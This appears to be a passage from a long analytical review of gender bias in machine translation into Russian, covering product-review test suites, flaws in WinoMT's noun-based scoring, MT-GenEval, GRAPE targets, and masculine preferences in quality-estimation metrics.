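| Sports and outdoors | 45.6 | 17 | 37 | 80 |
| Health and household | 21.9 | −31 | 29 | 87 |
| Home and kitchen | 19.7 | −22 | 7 | 84 |
| Pet supplies | 5.5 | −52 | −29 | 76 |
| Baby products | −28.1 | −77 | −58 | 74 |
| Beauty and personal care | −42.7 | −73 | −64 | 70 |
| All categories | 33.8 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 83.6 |

Gemini's total is close to zero because its masculine and feminine categories cancel out. It used masculine forms for the writer in 87 of the 100 video game reviews and feminine forms in 87 of the 100 baby product reviews. NLLB, an older translation model, shows a much clearer masculine default. It mostly chose the masculine even for beauty products, and its category scores differ by only 25 points, compared with 154 for Gemini.

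The average absolute value of the category scores roughly measures imbalance within categories. It is 53 points for Gemini and 54 for GPT-4.1, so the two are about equally imbalanced within categories, although only Gemini counts as balanced overall. Across the seven balanced systems, this average ranges from 50 to 55. SalamandraTA, whose total of 16.8 fell outside the balanced range, has the lowest average of all 40 systems, at 35.

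A total near zero therefore depends on which products are in the test. Without baby and beauty products, Gemini would score about 21 and count as masculine-leaning. Without video games, musical instruments and automotive products, it would score about −29 and count as feminine-leaning. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski likewise attribute the overall balance to the choice of categories.

Before the main test, the researchers tried their program on a separate set of 100 reviews, where Gemini scored −17.1, with 57 feminine reviews and 40 masculine. So the finding that no system leaned feminine holds for the suite's 1,000 reviews but could change with a different selection.

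Very different systems can have a score of zero:

- one that chooses masculine or feminine at random for each review
- one that makes every buyer of car parts a man and every buyer of cosmetics a woman, in equal numbers
- one that switches gender within every review
- one that never shows the writer's gender

The category scores expose the second of these, and the counts of mixed and x reviews expose the last two.

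Stereotypes may not be the only reason for the differences between categories. A model trained on Russian reviews may have learned that most people who write about cosmetics use feminine forms, which may be true of those reviews, but the gender it chose for any particular writer could still be wrong. Because each review was translated only once, the counts also don't show how strongly the model favored one form over the other. It is also unclear whether an even split between masculine and feminine forms is the right target.

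The pattern helps to separate the explanations for masculine output. A system that always used the masculine when gender was unknown would score near 100 in every category, as TranssionMT does. A system that followed stereotypes with no general preference would make some categories masculine and others feminine, as Gemini nearly does. Most systems fall between the two, with beauty and baby products leaning feminine and most other categories leaning masculine. This fits Manna and colleagues' Italian results, in which the general preference and the stereotypes also seemed partly separate.

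### Inconsistent reviews

A mixed review, which presents the customer as a man in one place and a woman in another, is wrong whatever the writer's gender, unless the writer is quoting someone or the program has made a mistake. Only 2.5% of the Russian translations were mixed, but ONLINE-G (189), ONLINE-W (188) and TranssionTranslate (147) produced more than half of them. Nearly a fifth of ONLINE-G's reviews were mixed, which makes its score of 2.3 much less impressive. Translating each sentence separately could cause this, because the system would then choose the gender again for each sentence.

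Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski found that categories with more feminine reviews also had more mixed ones, with a correlation of 0.71. They suggest that models tend to produce masculine first-person words, so some of these remain even when feminine ones become more common.

A simpler explanation fits the categories at least as well. Suppose a review has two gendered words and the system chooses each one separately, with a probability *p* of the feminine. The probability of a mixed review is then

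2p(1 − p)

This is highest when *p* is 0.5, so mixing should be most common where the system chooses masculine and feminine forms about equally often. Pet supplies, the most evenly divided category, did have the most reviews with mixed genders (171 of 4,000), compared with 109 for beauty, the most feminine category, and 28 for video games. Real systems are far more consistent than the formula implies, because earlier words influence later ones, but the same tendency would remain.

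### How far the labels can be trusted

The program found only 75.6% of the Russian first-person words that showed gender. The researchers say it performed well in Serbian and attribute the difference to the grammatical tags their language-processing tool supplies for each language. Russian grammar probably makes the task harder too, because "купила" without a pronoun can mean "I bought" or "she bought". Serbian usually adds "sam" ("am") for the first person, as in "kupila sam".

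The program can miss a quarter of the gendered words and still mislabel less than a quarter of the reviews, because a review with three feminine words gets the right label if the program finds any one of them. If misses were independent, the program would overlook every gendered word in 24% of reviews with one such word, 6% of those with two and 1.5% of those with three. Only 1.6% of the Russian translations have the label x, which suggests that most reviews contain several gendered words.

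Missed words are a bigger problem for counting inconsistent reviews. If a review has one masculine and one feminine word, the program has to find both to label it mixed. On the same assumption, it would find both only 57% of the time, and 37% of the time it would find only one and label the review masculine or feminine. The true number of inconsistent reviews is therefore probably higher than the published number.

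The main result is fairly secure against these errors. Mixed and x reviews make up 4.1% of the Russian translations. If all of them were really masculine, the overall score would rise from 33.8 to 37.9, and if all were feminine, it would fall to 29.7. For ONLINE-G, which has so many mixed reviews, the same calculation gives a range from −18 to 22. Errors among the reviews labelled masculine or feminine could also shift the scores if the program missed words of one gender more often than the other.

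The researchers have not established what the x reviews are. Some may avoid gender altogether, some may contain a translation error or words that the program missed, and some may use an inclusive form such as купил(а), which gives both endings. In the researchers' earlier study, the tagging tool mistook such forms for masculine nouns. ChatGPT's Russian translations in that study had inclusive forms only for beauty and for home and kitchen products, which might help explain why beauty has the most x reviews in the newer test.

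About 15 reviews in the suite contain an explicit gender cue, such as "I am pregnant", and all but one of these were written by women. Another 33 or so mention a husband or a wife, which makes one gender more likely but doesn't settle it. The score treats a masculine translation of a pregnant woman's review like any other masculine translation, even though it contradicts the source. There are too few explicit cues for this to affect the totals much, or for the suite to test how well systems use cues about the writer.

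### Human translators also chose the masculine

Professional translators and students also choose the masculine more often than not. *Gender and bias in Amazon review translations* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2024) covers 196 reviews, 14 in each of 14 product categories. The translators could not use machine translation and had no instructions about gender. Only two reviews indicated the writer's gender, and both writers were women.

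Manakhimova and Lapshinova-Koltunski later added translations by three language models, in a paper in EAMT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*. For this paper, people rather than a program labelled the Russian texts.

| Translator into Russian | Masculine | Feminine | Mixed | x | Feminine share of masculine and feminine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 88 | 36 | 1 | 71 | 29% |
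| Students | 91 | 27 | 0 | 78 | 23% |
| Llama | 101 | 24 | 8 | 63 | 19% |
| Mistral | 113 | 23 | 1 | 59 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 113 | 21 | 1 | 61 | 16% |

The 2024 paper gives a much higher feminine share for the Russian students, 39.8% of all reviews. This appears to be a mistake, because 39.8% is exactly the share of their reviews labelled x.

Women translators often chose masculine forms such as я купил for the writer, though they would say я купила about themselves. All the students translating into Russian were women, yet they made the writer a man more than three times as often as a woman. Women professionals translated 176 of the reviews and used the masculine in about 80 and the feminine in about 32. Men translated only 20, too few for a useful comparison.

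This is good evidence that people extend the masculine default to an unknown "I". It also makes the systems' masculine majority less surprising, since the systems learn partly from human translations. But the translators were less one-sided than the machines, including the earlier systems in the 2024 study (Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5). Imitating such translators would explain a masculine majority, but not one as large as those systems produced.

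The human translators also associated products with a gender. They used the feminine in nearly all the beauty reviews and in none of the musical instrument reviews. For each product, the 2023 machine translations used the feminine less often than the human ones did. Two reviews contained cues that the writer was a woman. Every human translator used the feminine for both, but most of the versions from machine translation systems mixed masculine and feminine forms. ChatGPT used the correct gender in both reviews.

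In the newer test, 32% of the reviews with a consistent gender were feminine, slightly more than in the professionals' translations. The two tests used different reviews, so this does not show that machines had matched professional translators. The newer test has a category for baby products, which the earlier one lacked, and its feminine total depends heavily on that category and the one for beauty.

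Manakhimova and Lapshinova-Koltunski also tested whether the emotion in a review affects the choice of gender. A program identified love as one of the two most likely emotions in 27 reviews. When the professionals chose a gender, they used the feminine in 56% of these reviews and 25% of the others. The students' figures were 56% and 18%, and Llama's were 47% and 15%. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4 or Mistral.

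This result is promising, but each of those higher percentages comes from only 16 or 17 reviews. The researchers tested eight emotions in five sets of translations, so a few significant results could arise by chance. The type of product reviewed may also explain more of the effect than the paper suggests. The paper notes that, of the nine "love" reviews the professionals translated with feminine forms, six fell outside the two categories it treats as feminine, "beauty" and "home and kitchen". But those six include reviews of toys and games, the next most feminine category in the 2024 study.

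### Newer systems

Companies have since replaced many of the models in the 2025 test, so its scores do not describe the best systems available at the end of 2026. An update was possible, because WMT (2026) added English-to-Russian translation to its main comparison on 5 May 2026. However, none of the eight test-suite papers in the conference programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), is about first-person gender. The only one about gender concerns occupations in Turkish-to-English translation, where the system has to choose a pronoun instead of a verb ending.

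## How gender tests misread masculine nouns

Tests of gender in translation often check only the noun for a person. If the English has "she", they accept only a feminine noun. In Russian the ordinary word for a woman doctor is the masculine врач (vrach), so these tests count many good translations as errors. A low Russian score can mean that a system translated women as men, or that it wrote normal Russian that the scoring program marks as wrong.

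### How WinoMT scores a translation

WinoMT, the test by Stanovsky and colleagues, has 3,888 English sentences, each with a pronoun that refers to a person in some occupation or role. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240.

Once a system has translated the sentences, an alignment program matches English words with Russian ones to find the noun for the person in question. A morphological parser, which labels words with their grammatical features, then identifies the noun's gender. If this gender matches the English pronoun, the translation counts as correct. Gender accuracy is the share of correct translations. The method needs no human translations, so researchers can easily extend it to new languages. In Russian, however, it does not check the verb.

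In Russian translations of "The doctor finished her shift", "her" usually becomes свою (svoyu), which can also mean "his" or "my". Its feminine ending agrees with смену (smenu, "shift") and does not indicate the doctor's gender. Only the noun for "doctor" and the verb can show that she is a woman.

| Translation | Noun alone | Noun and verb together |
|---|---|---|
| Врач закончил свою смену (vrach zakonchil) | Wrong | Wrong |
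| Врач закончила свою смену (vrach zakonchila) | Wrong | Correct |
| Врачиха закончила свою смену (vrachikha zakonchila) | Correct | Correct |

A test that checks only the noun marks the natural feminine version, врач with a feminine verb, as wrong and the rude врачиха as correct. It gives врач the same score whether the verb is masculine or feminine, although only the feminine verb tells the reader that the doctor is a woman. A developer who trained a system to write врачиха would raise its score but make its Russian worse.

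If a feminine verb is enough for a translation to count as feminine, the second version is marked correct. The rude version still passes, since neither method checks tone. The first version is less clearly an error than it appears in the table, because Russian speakers sometimes use a masculine verb for a woman doctor. Here, though, the masculine verb loses information in the English.

Some sentences have no verb that could show the person's gender in Russian, such as WinoMT's "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". Stanovsky and colleagues treat the Spanish "el panadero" followed by "ella" ("she") as a biased translation, since Spanish has the feminine "panadera". In Russian, the baker can be the masculine пекаря (pekarya), and only the pronoun она (ona, "she") shows that the baker is a woman. A fair scoring program for Russian would therefore have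 to check pronouns too.

A parser that labels врач (vrach, "doctor") masculine is right about the word, but it is a mistake to treat that label as the gender of the person. Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, a guide to annotating Russian grammar, lists председатель (predsedatel', "chairman") among nouns that are masculine "without any relation to sex".

### Why Russian scores are lower than guessing

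The first WinoMT results, from 2019, were low in most languages and especially low in Russian.

| System, 2019 | Russian | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 37.7% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Microsoft Translator | 36.8% | 47.3% | 74.1% |
| Amazon Translate | 39.7% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| SYSTRAN | 37.3% | 45.6% | 48.6% |

A system that used a masculine noun for everyone would score 47%, because 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences have a masculine pronoun. All four Russian scores are lower. Using masculine nouns for women cannot by itself bring a score below 47%, so the test must also have rejected many translations about men.

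Some of these rejections probably came from the parser. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) reports WinoMT scores between 34.1% and 47.7% for eight Russian systems. WinoMT could not determine the gender of about 13% of the Russian nouns, compared with less than 2% in Czech, German and Polish, and it counts such nouns as errors. With 13% of its nouns unrecognised, a system that always used the masculine would score 41% instead of 47%.

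In Czech and Polish, 10% to 15% of nouns also went unrecognised at first. Kocmi and colleagues solved this by listing the usual translations of each occupation in all their grammatical cases, and suggested doing the same for Russian. Some Polish occupations have no common feminine noun, so they also counted a masculine noun as feminine if it had "pani" ("Mrs") in front of it. A natural equivalent in Russian would be to count врач as feminine when a feminine verb follows it.

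OPPO's translation systems scored 78.7% in Czech, 75.9% in German, 68.2% in Polish and 43.2% in Russian. If the test failed to recognise 13% of the Russian nouns and all of them were correct, the Russian score would rise only to about 56%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the normal use of masculine nouns for women, or a weaker Russian system.

Another test, from *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2021), separates the parser's failures from the translation system's errors by marking nouns as "inconclusive" when the parser cannot determine their gender. This would not help with врач, because the parser can recognise it as masculine and the test would then count it as wrong.

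### How much of the low accuracy is an artefact

In their recent study of sampled translations, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the same kind of noun check. They report Russian gender accuracy of 48% to 51% on sentences with a clear gender, while their best system, Tower+, reached 87% in Spanish. The parser labels some masculine Russian nouns "neutral", which also affects these scores. For most ambiguous sentences, "neutral" is the expected answer, so a masculine translation can count as correct.

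The published scores need some correction, however. Each system's overall score should be the weighted average of its scores on 1,584 sentences that fit a stereotype, 1,584 that go against one, and WinoMT's other 720 sentences. The figures match this for 15 of the 16 system-language pairs. They also show that the scores labelled "unambiguous" cover only the sentences that fit a stereotype. Averaging the two groups of 1,584 gives lower Russian scores for the three older systems.

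| System | Published as "unambiguous" | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 48.6% | 40.9% |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 48.4% | 40.9% |
| M2M100 | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Tower+ 9B | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Tower+ in Russian is the only combination whose published scores are inconsistent. Its score of 48.25% on the "ambiguous" sentences does not match its overall score, but 38.25% would, so the figure may be a misprint. The other three systems scored 33% to 34% on these sentences in Russian, about the same as in Spanish and Ukrainian.

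The 720 sentences are also not all ambiguous, since 240 have a masculine pronoun and 240 a feminine one. A system that always used the masculine would score 33.3%, and the "neutral" label would hardly change this, because it would add a correct answer for an ambiguous sentence but remove one for a sentence with "he". The label can inflate the score on ambiguous sentences, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues say, but the published totals show little sign of this.

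Even perfect Russian would score poorly on this kind of test. Suppose an ordinary feminine noun existed for 44 in every 160 of WinoMT's occupations, as in Garnham and Yakovlev's list, and a translator used it wherever possible and the masculine noun with feminine agreement elsewhere. The translator would be right about every person but would score only

(100% + 44/160) / 2 = 64%

on sentences divided equally between men and women. If the parser failed on 13% of the nouns, this would fall to 55%. A system that ignored "she" and always used the masculine would score 50%, or 44% with the same failures. The test would thus separate the best possible translator from a very biased system by only 11 to 14 points. WinoMT's real mix of occupations may be more favourable, but Tower+'s 52% could conceal much better use of gender cues than the number suggests.

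Manual checks confirm that vocabulary is part of the problem. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) examined nine occupations whose gender three Russian systems often got wrong. In eight, the systems had used a masculine noun for a woman. Four of these (CEO, physician, lawyer and sheriff) have no feminine form, according to the researchers. The feminine for "driver", водительница (voditel'nitsa), is barely used, but "salesperson" has an everyday feminine form, продавщица (prodavshchitsa, "saleswoman").

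The ninth was "mechanic", which the test recorded as feminine when the English had "he". Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute this to confusion with механика (mekhanika), the science of mechanics. But механика is also the accusative of механик (mekhanik, "mechanic"), so a correct translation of "thanked the mechanic" might produce the same result if the parser mistook it for the feminine noun.

Choubey and colleagues found a gap between the noun check and human judges (34% against 80%). If that gap were typical, most of the recorded errors would be artefacts of the check. But it concerns only one system, and OPUS-MT's samples for the woman mechanic were all masculine, which suggests real errors.

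Stanovsky and colleagues also tried adding "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's Russian score rose from 37.7% to 48.9%. The occupations were the same, so missing vocabulary cannot explain the lower score on the original sentences. In at least some cases, the system could produce a noun of the right gender but had not done so when the pronoun was the only clue.

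They checked their method by asking native speakers to mark the gender of the person in 100 translations for each system and language. The automatic labels matched the speakers' answers in more than 85% of cases in every language. If the Russian speakers took account of verbs, the 2019 output cannot have contained many sentences like врач закончила, but they may have judged only the highlighted noun, in which case the check could not detect this problem.

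Researchers could settle the question by hand-labelling Russian translations of sentences with "she", recording the gender of the noun, adjectives, verb and pronouns separately, and comparing occupations that have an ordinary feminine noun with those that don't. They would count an all-masculine translation as a failure to convey the gender cue, but not one with a masculine noun and a feminine verb. Staliūnaitė and colleagues already have a list of the occupations without an ordinary feminine noun, so most of the work would be labelling.

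### Comparing words with two reference translations

A test can avoid the parser by using human translations that differ only in gender. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) took English sentences from Wikipedia, changed "she" to "he" or the reverse, and had professionals translate both versions into Russian and seven other languages. They made the second translation by editing the first, which kept out unrelated differences. The instructions discouraged unnatural gender marking.

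The scoring program marks a translation wrong if it contains any word that occurs only in the reference with the wrong gender. For "The doctor finished her shift", the correct reference might be врач закончила смену and the wrong one врач закончил смену. Only закончил is unique to the wrong reference, so a translation fails if it uses закончил instead of закончила. Врач is in both references, so it doesn't affect the result, which solves the main problem with WinoMT.

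The method has the opposite weakness in that it can miss real errors. If a system writes врач завершил смену (vrach zavershil smenu, "the doctor completed the shift"), the verb is wrongly masculine, but the translation passes because the reference uses a different verb. Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem with synonyms. The method can also reject good Russian. If the references use учительница (uchitel'nitsa) and учитель (uchitel') for "teacher", a translation with the masculine noun and a feminine verb fails.

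The main test has 600 sentences in 300 pairs, and a pair counts only if the system gets both versions right. Currey and colleagues trained their own models, and the basic Russian one got 79.7% of pairs right, against 71.0% for German and 63.0% for French. In WinoMT, Russian had come far behind German. The models had different training text, so the higher score does not prove that Russian is easier. The Russian model's translations also had less wording in common with the references, so the program may have missed more errors in them. Still, a model that ignored the pronoun could hardly have reached 79.7%, so the result is evidence that noun-only scores underestimate the use of cues in Russian.

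In a second set of 1,100 sentences, the gender cue comes in an earlier sentence. Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems on 600 of these and found the gender correct in 57% to 58% of the Russian translations. Because people judged the gender, neither the parser nor synonyms can explain the low scores. The set has equal numbers of men and women, so a system that translates one sentence at a time, without access to the cue, should score close to 50%.

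The human judgements of Russian may be unreliable too. Two translators also judged the reference translations, without knowing that these were human work. Their agreement on the Russian references was 0.16, compared with 0.89 for Spanish, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Currey and colleagues suspect that some judges rejected correct references, and they used the scores of whichever judge accepted more. Perhaps one Russian judge objected to masculine nouns for women, but agreement was also poor in French and Hindi (0.25), so the cause may have nothing to do with Russian grammar.

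MT-GenEval also uses BLEU, a score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with the reference, to compare the quality of translations about men and women. In Russian, the three commercial systems scored 12.9 to 15.3 points higher on sentences about men. Gender errors cause part of this gap, since a word with the wrong ending doesn't match the reference. But a German speaker who checked a sample of the German output found that many translations about women were also worse in parts unrelated to gender.

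### Judging many translations together

All these tests need a cue in the source. For ambiguous sentences, researchers can look at the share of masculine translations over many sentences instead, or at variation among samples of one sentence, as entropy does. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, take the first approach with a measure called GRAPE:

GRAPE = (share of masculine translations − expected share) / expected share

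Murillo and colleagues applied this calculation to Basque. A score of 0 means the share of masculine translations is as expected, and a score of 1 means it is twice as high. The same formula works for feminine translations.

The sentences come from GAMBIT, a corpus of 9,805 short English texts with no cue to the worker's gender. A language model wrote them, and experts in gender studies and social policy discarded those that were unnatural or not ambiguous. The texts cover all 436 groups in an international classification of occupations, with an average of 22.5 per group. A later corpus, GAMBIT+, is used to test automatic quality scores.

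Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested six systems in French and Greek, but not Russian. In French, 96% of Google Translate's gendered translations were masculine, a score of 0.92 against an expected share of 50%. On average, the systems gave the same gender to more than 80% of the texts in 374 of the 436 groups. As with the product reviews, a total for all occupations would not show this.

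A language model also labels each occupation in the translation as masculine, feminine or unclear. In French and Greek it was right at least 98% of the time. In Russian, its labels would depend on its instructions. A model that used only the noun would label every врач masculine. One that also used the rest of the sentence would have to label врач работает (vrach rabotayet, "the doctor works") unclear, because the present-tense verb doesn't show gender. GRAPE leaves out unclear cases. They made up less than 15% of the French and Greek translations on average, but would probably be much more common in Russian.

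### What share of masculine forms would be fair

GRAPE needs an expected share, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, argue against equal shares because most occupations do not have equal numbers of men and women, so a translator that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting society. They define bias as exaggerating the real imbalance.

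They translated sentences about 742 occupations from Hungarian, which has one word for "he" and "she", into English with Google Translate. Since the program gave one answer per sentence, they compared it with the best single answer, the pronoun of the majority. If 60% of the people in a job are women, "she" misrepresents 40% and "he" misrepresents 60%. The bias score is the extra error divided by the smallest possible error:

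(60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5

They repeated the comparison with American employment statistics, and with a Hungarian survey about how masculine or feminine people considered 100 of the jobs.

| Benchmark | Jobs with the wrong pronoun | "He" where "she" was expected | "She" where "he" was expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian employment | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| American employment | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public perception | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

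The last two columns give shares of the jobs for which the benchmark called for that pronoun. Google Translate leaned masculine by every benchmark, but the error varied by a factor of two. The survey covered fewer jobs. For those jobs, the error measured against employment in Hungary was 30%, so the translations matched people's ideas about jobs better than they matched actual employment.

The best translator by Farkas and Németh's measure would make every worker a woman in a job that is 60% female, which erases the men and exaggerates the imbalance. Their measure scores this output 0, meaning no bias, but GRAPE with the same employment figures gives it a feminine score of 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67, which indicates bias.

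Equal shares require no assumption about who does a job, whereas a system that follows labour statistics would repeat today's imbalance in every text. Those statistics also differ between countries, and Russian is spoken in several. However, following them gives the reader a realistic picture of the workforce.

Public perception is hard to defend as a target because it includes the stereotypes that a bias test is supposed to detect. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that translations matched stereotypes slightly better than they matched employment data, and treated this as a sign of bias. If public perception were the target, the same finding would count in the system's favour.

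The last candidate standard is native usage, meaning what Russian writers use when they don't know the person's gender. This is the natural standard for fluent Russian, and it favours the masculine. But nearly all masculine output would then be acceptable, even though the reading experiments suggest that Russian readers often take masculine nouns to mean men. Applying this standard also requires evidence about how people translate ambiguous sentences, such as the product reviews in which professionals used the feminine in 29% of the texts with a consistent gender.

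In an invented example, a system translates 100 ambiguous past-tense sentences about a doctor. It always writes врач, with a masculine verb 80 times and a feminine verb 20 times. The expected shares below are also invented, except the first.

| Target | Expected masculine share | GRAPE score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.60 | Too masculine |
| Labour statistics | 30% | 1.67 | Far too masculine |
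| Public perception | 45% | 0.78 | Too masculine |
| Native usage | 90% | −0.11 | Slightly too feminine |

The order could change for another job. If 98% of electricians were men, the same 80 masculine verbs would score −0.18 against labour statistics and count as too feminine.

These scores use the verb to determine gender. If the program used only the noun, it would count all 100 translations as masculine, and the score against equal shares would rise from 0.60 to the maximum of 1.00, even though the Russian would be the same.

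## How automatic quality scores treat masculine and feminine versions

A gender test covers only a small part of what a translation system does, so developers mostly rely on general quality scores. Some of these come from a quality estimation metric, a program that scores a translation against the source text, without a human translation for comparison. When the source doesn't specify a person's gender, most metrics score the masculine version slightly higher than the feminine one, whereas a neutral metric would score them equally. Developers also use metrics to select training text and to choose among possible translations, so this bias could make later translations more masculine.

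### The preference and where it could lead

Many metrics are neural models that have learned from human ratings of translations. CometKiwi, for example, gives each translation a score from 0 to 1. A general language model can also serve as a metric if a prompt asks it for a score out of 100. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 metrics of both kinds. They took ambiguous English sentences from MT-GenEval, whose professional translations come in pairs that differ only in gender, and calculated

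score ratio = score of the feminine version / score of the masculine version

In eight languages, including Russian, the masculine version generally scored higher. The only exceptions the researchers name are two versions of Google's MetricX in German, where the difference was not significant. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found ratios below 1, where 1 means no preference, for five metrics, some of them newer, in all six languages it tested, none of them Russian. Most were between 0.96 and 1. A scorer based on GPT-4.1-mini had ratios of about 0.97.

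A gap of a few per cent matters more when developers filter training data, because they discard sentence pairs that score below a threshold. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical threshold of 0.8 to Italian translations of ambiguous sentences, scored with the largest version of CometKiwi. That threshold would keep 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones, so a collection that began with equal numbers would end up 46% feminine. The effect should be smaller when the English shows the person's gender, because the same metric gave correct feminine and masculine Russian translations of such sentences almost identical scores. The researchers did not train a system on filtered text, so it is an inference that such a system would write more masculine forms.

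The researchers measured the effect of using a metric to choose the output. TowerInstruct produced 50 candidate translations of each ambiguous sentence in six languages, including Russian, and the candidate with the highest metric score became the output. The researchers then compared how often the output contained words found only in the masculine human translation with how often it contained words found only in the feminine one.

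| Selection method | Lead of masculine over feminine matches |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step, no metric | 45.7 |
| CometKiwi 22 chooses among 50 candidates | 46.8 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL chooses among 50 candidates | 43.5 |

Neither metric changed the masculine lead much, so most of it must come from the translation system. The results also don't fit a simple feedback loop, because CometKiwi 23 XXL is more biased toward the masculine on ambiguous sentences than CometKiwi 22, yet it narrowed the lead. Candidate translations differ in many ways besides gender, and those differences may have decided most of the choices. The figures are averages over the six languages, so the effect in Russian could differ.

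A metric's preference for the masculine could also affect how it ranks systems, though this is only an inference and the effect is probably small. Suppose a metric scores masculine versions at 0.85 and feminine ones at 0.83, and one sentence in ten is ambiguous in gender. A system that always chose the masculine would then beat an otherwise identical one that always chose the feminine by 0.002, or 0.2 points out of 100. That could matter only if systems were nearly tied. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of a related problem, that automatic scores may favour systems that used quality estimation to choose their output. WMT bases its official ranking on human judgements.

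### When the source shows the person's gender

If the English has "she", the feminine version is correct and should score higher than the masculine one. Zaranis and colleagues counted an error whenever a metric failed to score the correct version higher. In Russian, all 11 metrics made more errors when the person was a woman, with 1.2 to 2.5 times as many as when the person was a man. Russian was the only one of the eight languages where every metric showed this pattern. CometKiwi 22 had one of the highest Russian ratios, 2.5, but its errors were fairly rare, averaging 11% across the languages. Ratios as round as 2.5 and 2.0 also suggest that the Russian figures are based on small counts.

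The imbalance was much greater when the cue came in an earlier sentence. The metrics are designed for single sentences, so the researchers added the earlier sentence to the source and its machine translation to the output. CometKiwi 22 then made nearly 11 times as many errors about women as about men in Russian, the highest ratio in the study. The researchers suspect that the translated context pushed the metric towards the masculine. This would happen if the machine translation had already turned the woman into a man, because the masculine version of the next sentence would then match it better.

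A metric that scores masculine and feminine versions equally isn't necessarily fair, because it may also miss mistakes about a woman's gender. Mistral 7B, a small language model, came close to parity on ambiguous sentences, with an average ratio of 0.996. But when an earlier sentence showed the person's gender, it gave the correct and incorrect versions the same score 85% of the time.

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to treat ambiguous sentences differently from those with a gender cue. A language model checks the source for gender cues and writes versions of the translation with other genders. The more an existing metric's scores suggest bias, the more the final score depends on a language model's assessment. With CometKiwi 22 as the existing metric, the score ratio for ambiguous sentences in Spanish rose from 0.983 to 0.995. For Hindi sentences with a cue, the correct version scored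 higher in 74% of cases, up from 55%.

### The Russian results in GAMBIT+

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, built from the ambiguous English texts of the GAMBIT corpus for WMT's 2025 comparison of metrics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into 11 languages with grammatical gender, then produced a second version with the worker's gender changed. It also translated the English into Finnish and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender, so each pair of versions had three possible sources. This gave 33 language pairs with 8,771 texts in each.

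One text reads "The Professor delivered an engaging lecture on quantum mechanics to a packed auditorium". Its Russian versions begin профессор прочитал (professor prochital, masculine) and профессор прочитала (professor prochitala, feminine), and differ only in the verb ending.

The researchers analysed ten metrics. For each pair of versions they calculated

normalised difference = 100 × |masculine score − feminine score| / *R*

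where *R* is the range of the metric's observed scores. If a metric's scores ran from 0.6 to 0.8 and it gave the two versions 0.75 and 0.72, the normalised difference would be 15%. It would be the same if the feminine version had the higher score, because the formula ignores the sign.

| Translation into | Wording that differs in the example | English source | Finnish source | Turkish source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
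| Russian | прочитал / прочитала | 25.63 | 16.38 | 15.49 |
| Ukrainian | професор провів / професорка провела | 21.64 | 12.93 | 12.90 |
| Spanish | el profesor / la profesora | 11.79 | 12.32 | 12.32 |
| French | le professeur / la professeure | 9.47 | 8.95 | 9.13 |

In absolute terms, CometKiwi 22's scores for the two versions differed by an average of 0.01 on its scale from 0 to 1. The Russian figure for English sources does not mean that gender moves a score by a quarter of the metric's scale. *R* cannot cover all of the individual scores from the metric UvA-MT, because that metric's average difference is 104.29%. The published ranges are also very narrow, so they may be ranges of averages.

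The larger differences with English sources are also doubtful. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that English, which has "he" and "she", may strengthen associations between jobs and genders, but they note that this doesn't explain why some target languages show no such effect. A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT ran only on English sources, so the English averages include a metric that the other averages lack. If the remaining nine metrics average about 15.9 in Russian whatever the source, UvA-MT needs an average of about 113 to account for the English figure:

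(9 × 15.9 + 113) / 10 = 25.6

The other languages support this explanation. The averages are much higher with English sources in seven of the 11 target languages. On the same assumption, UvA-MT's implied average across those seven is 104.5, almost exactly its published average. In the other four, which include Spanish and French, the implied values are 7 to 17, as if UvA-MT had no scores there. WMT (2025) lists six of the seven languages (all but Italian) as targets from English in its evaluation task, but lists none of the other four.

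The Finnish and Turkish columns are therefore better for comparing target languages. Russian still has larger differences than Spanish and French, but by about 4 and 7 points instead of 14 and 16. Only Arabic and Icelandic are at a similar level.

These averages don't show which version scored higher, so Filandrianos and colleagues also averaged the signed differences for each occupation over all the languages. The ten occupations with the largest average differences in favour of the masculine, including ships' engineers and plumbers, ranged from 15.4% to 18.0%, and every metric scored the masculine version higher for all ten. The ten with the largest differences in favour of the feminine, including fashion models, child care workers and midwives, ranged from 0.8% to 7.2%, so very few of the several hundred occupations can have had a noticeable difference in that direction. MetricX-25-QE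 scored the feminine version higher for all ten of these occupations, but rankedCOMET scored the masculine version higher for eight of them.

This is good evidence of a general masculine tendency combined with stereotypes, but it does not show the effect for Russian specifically. Zaranis and colleagues provide the evidence that masculine versions score higher than feminine ones in Russian.

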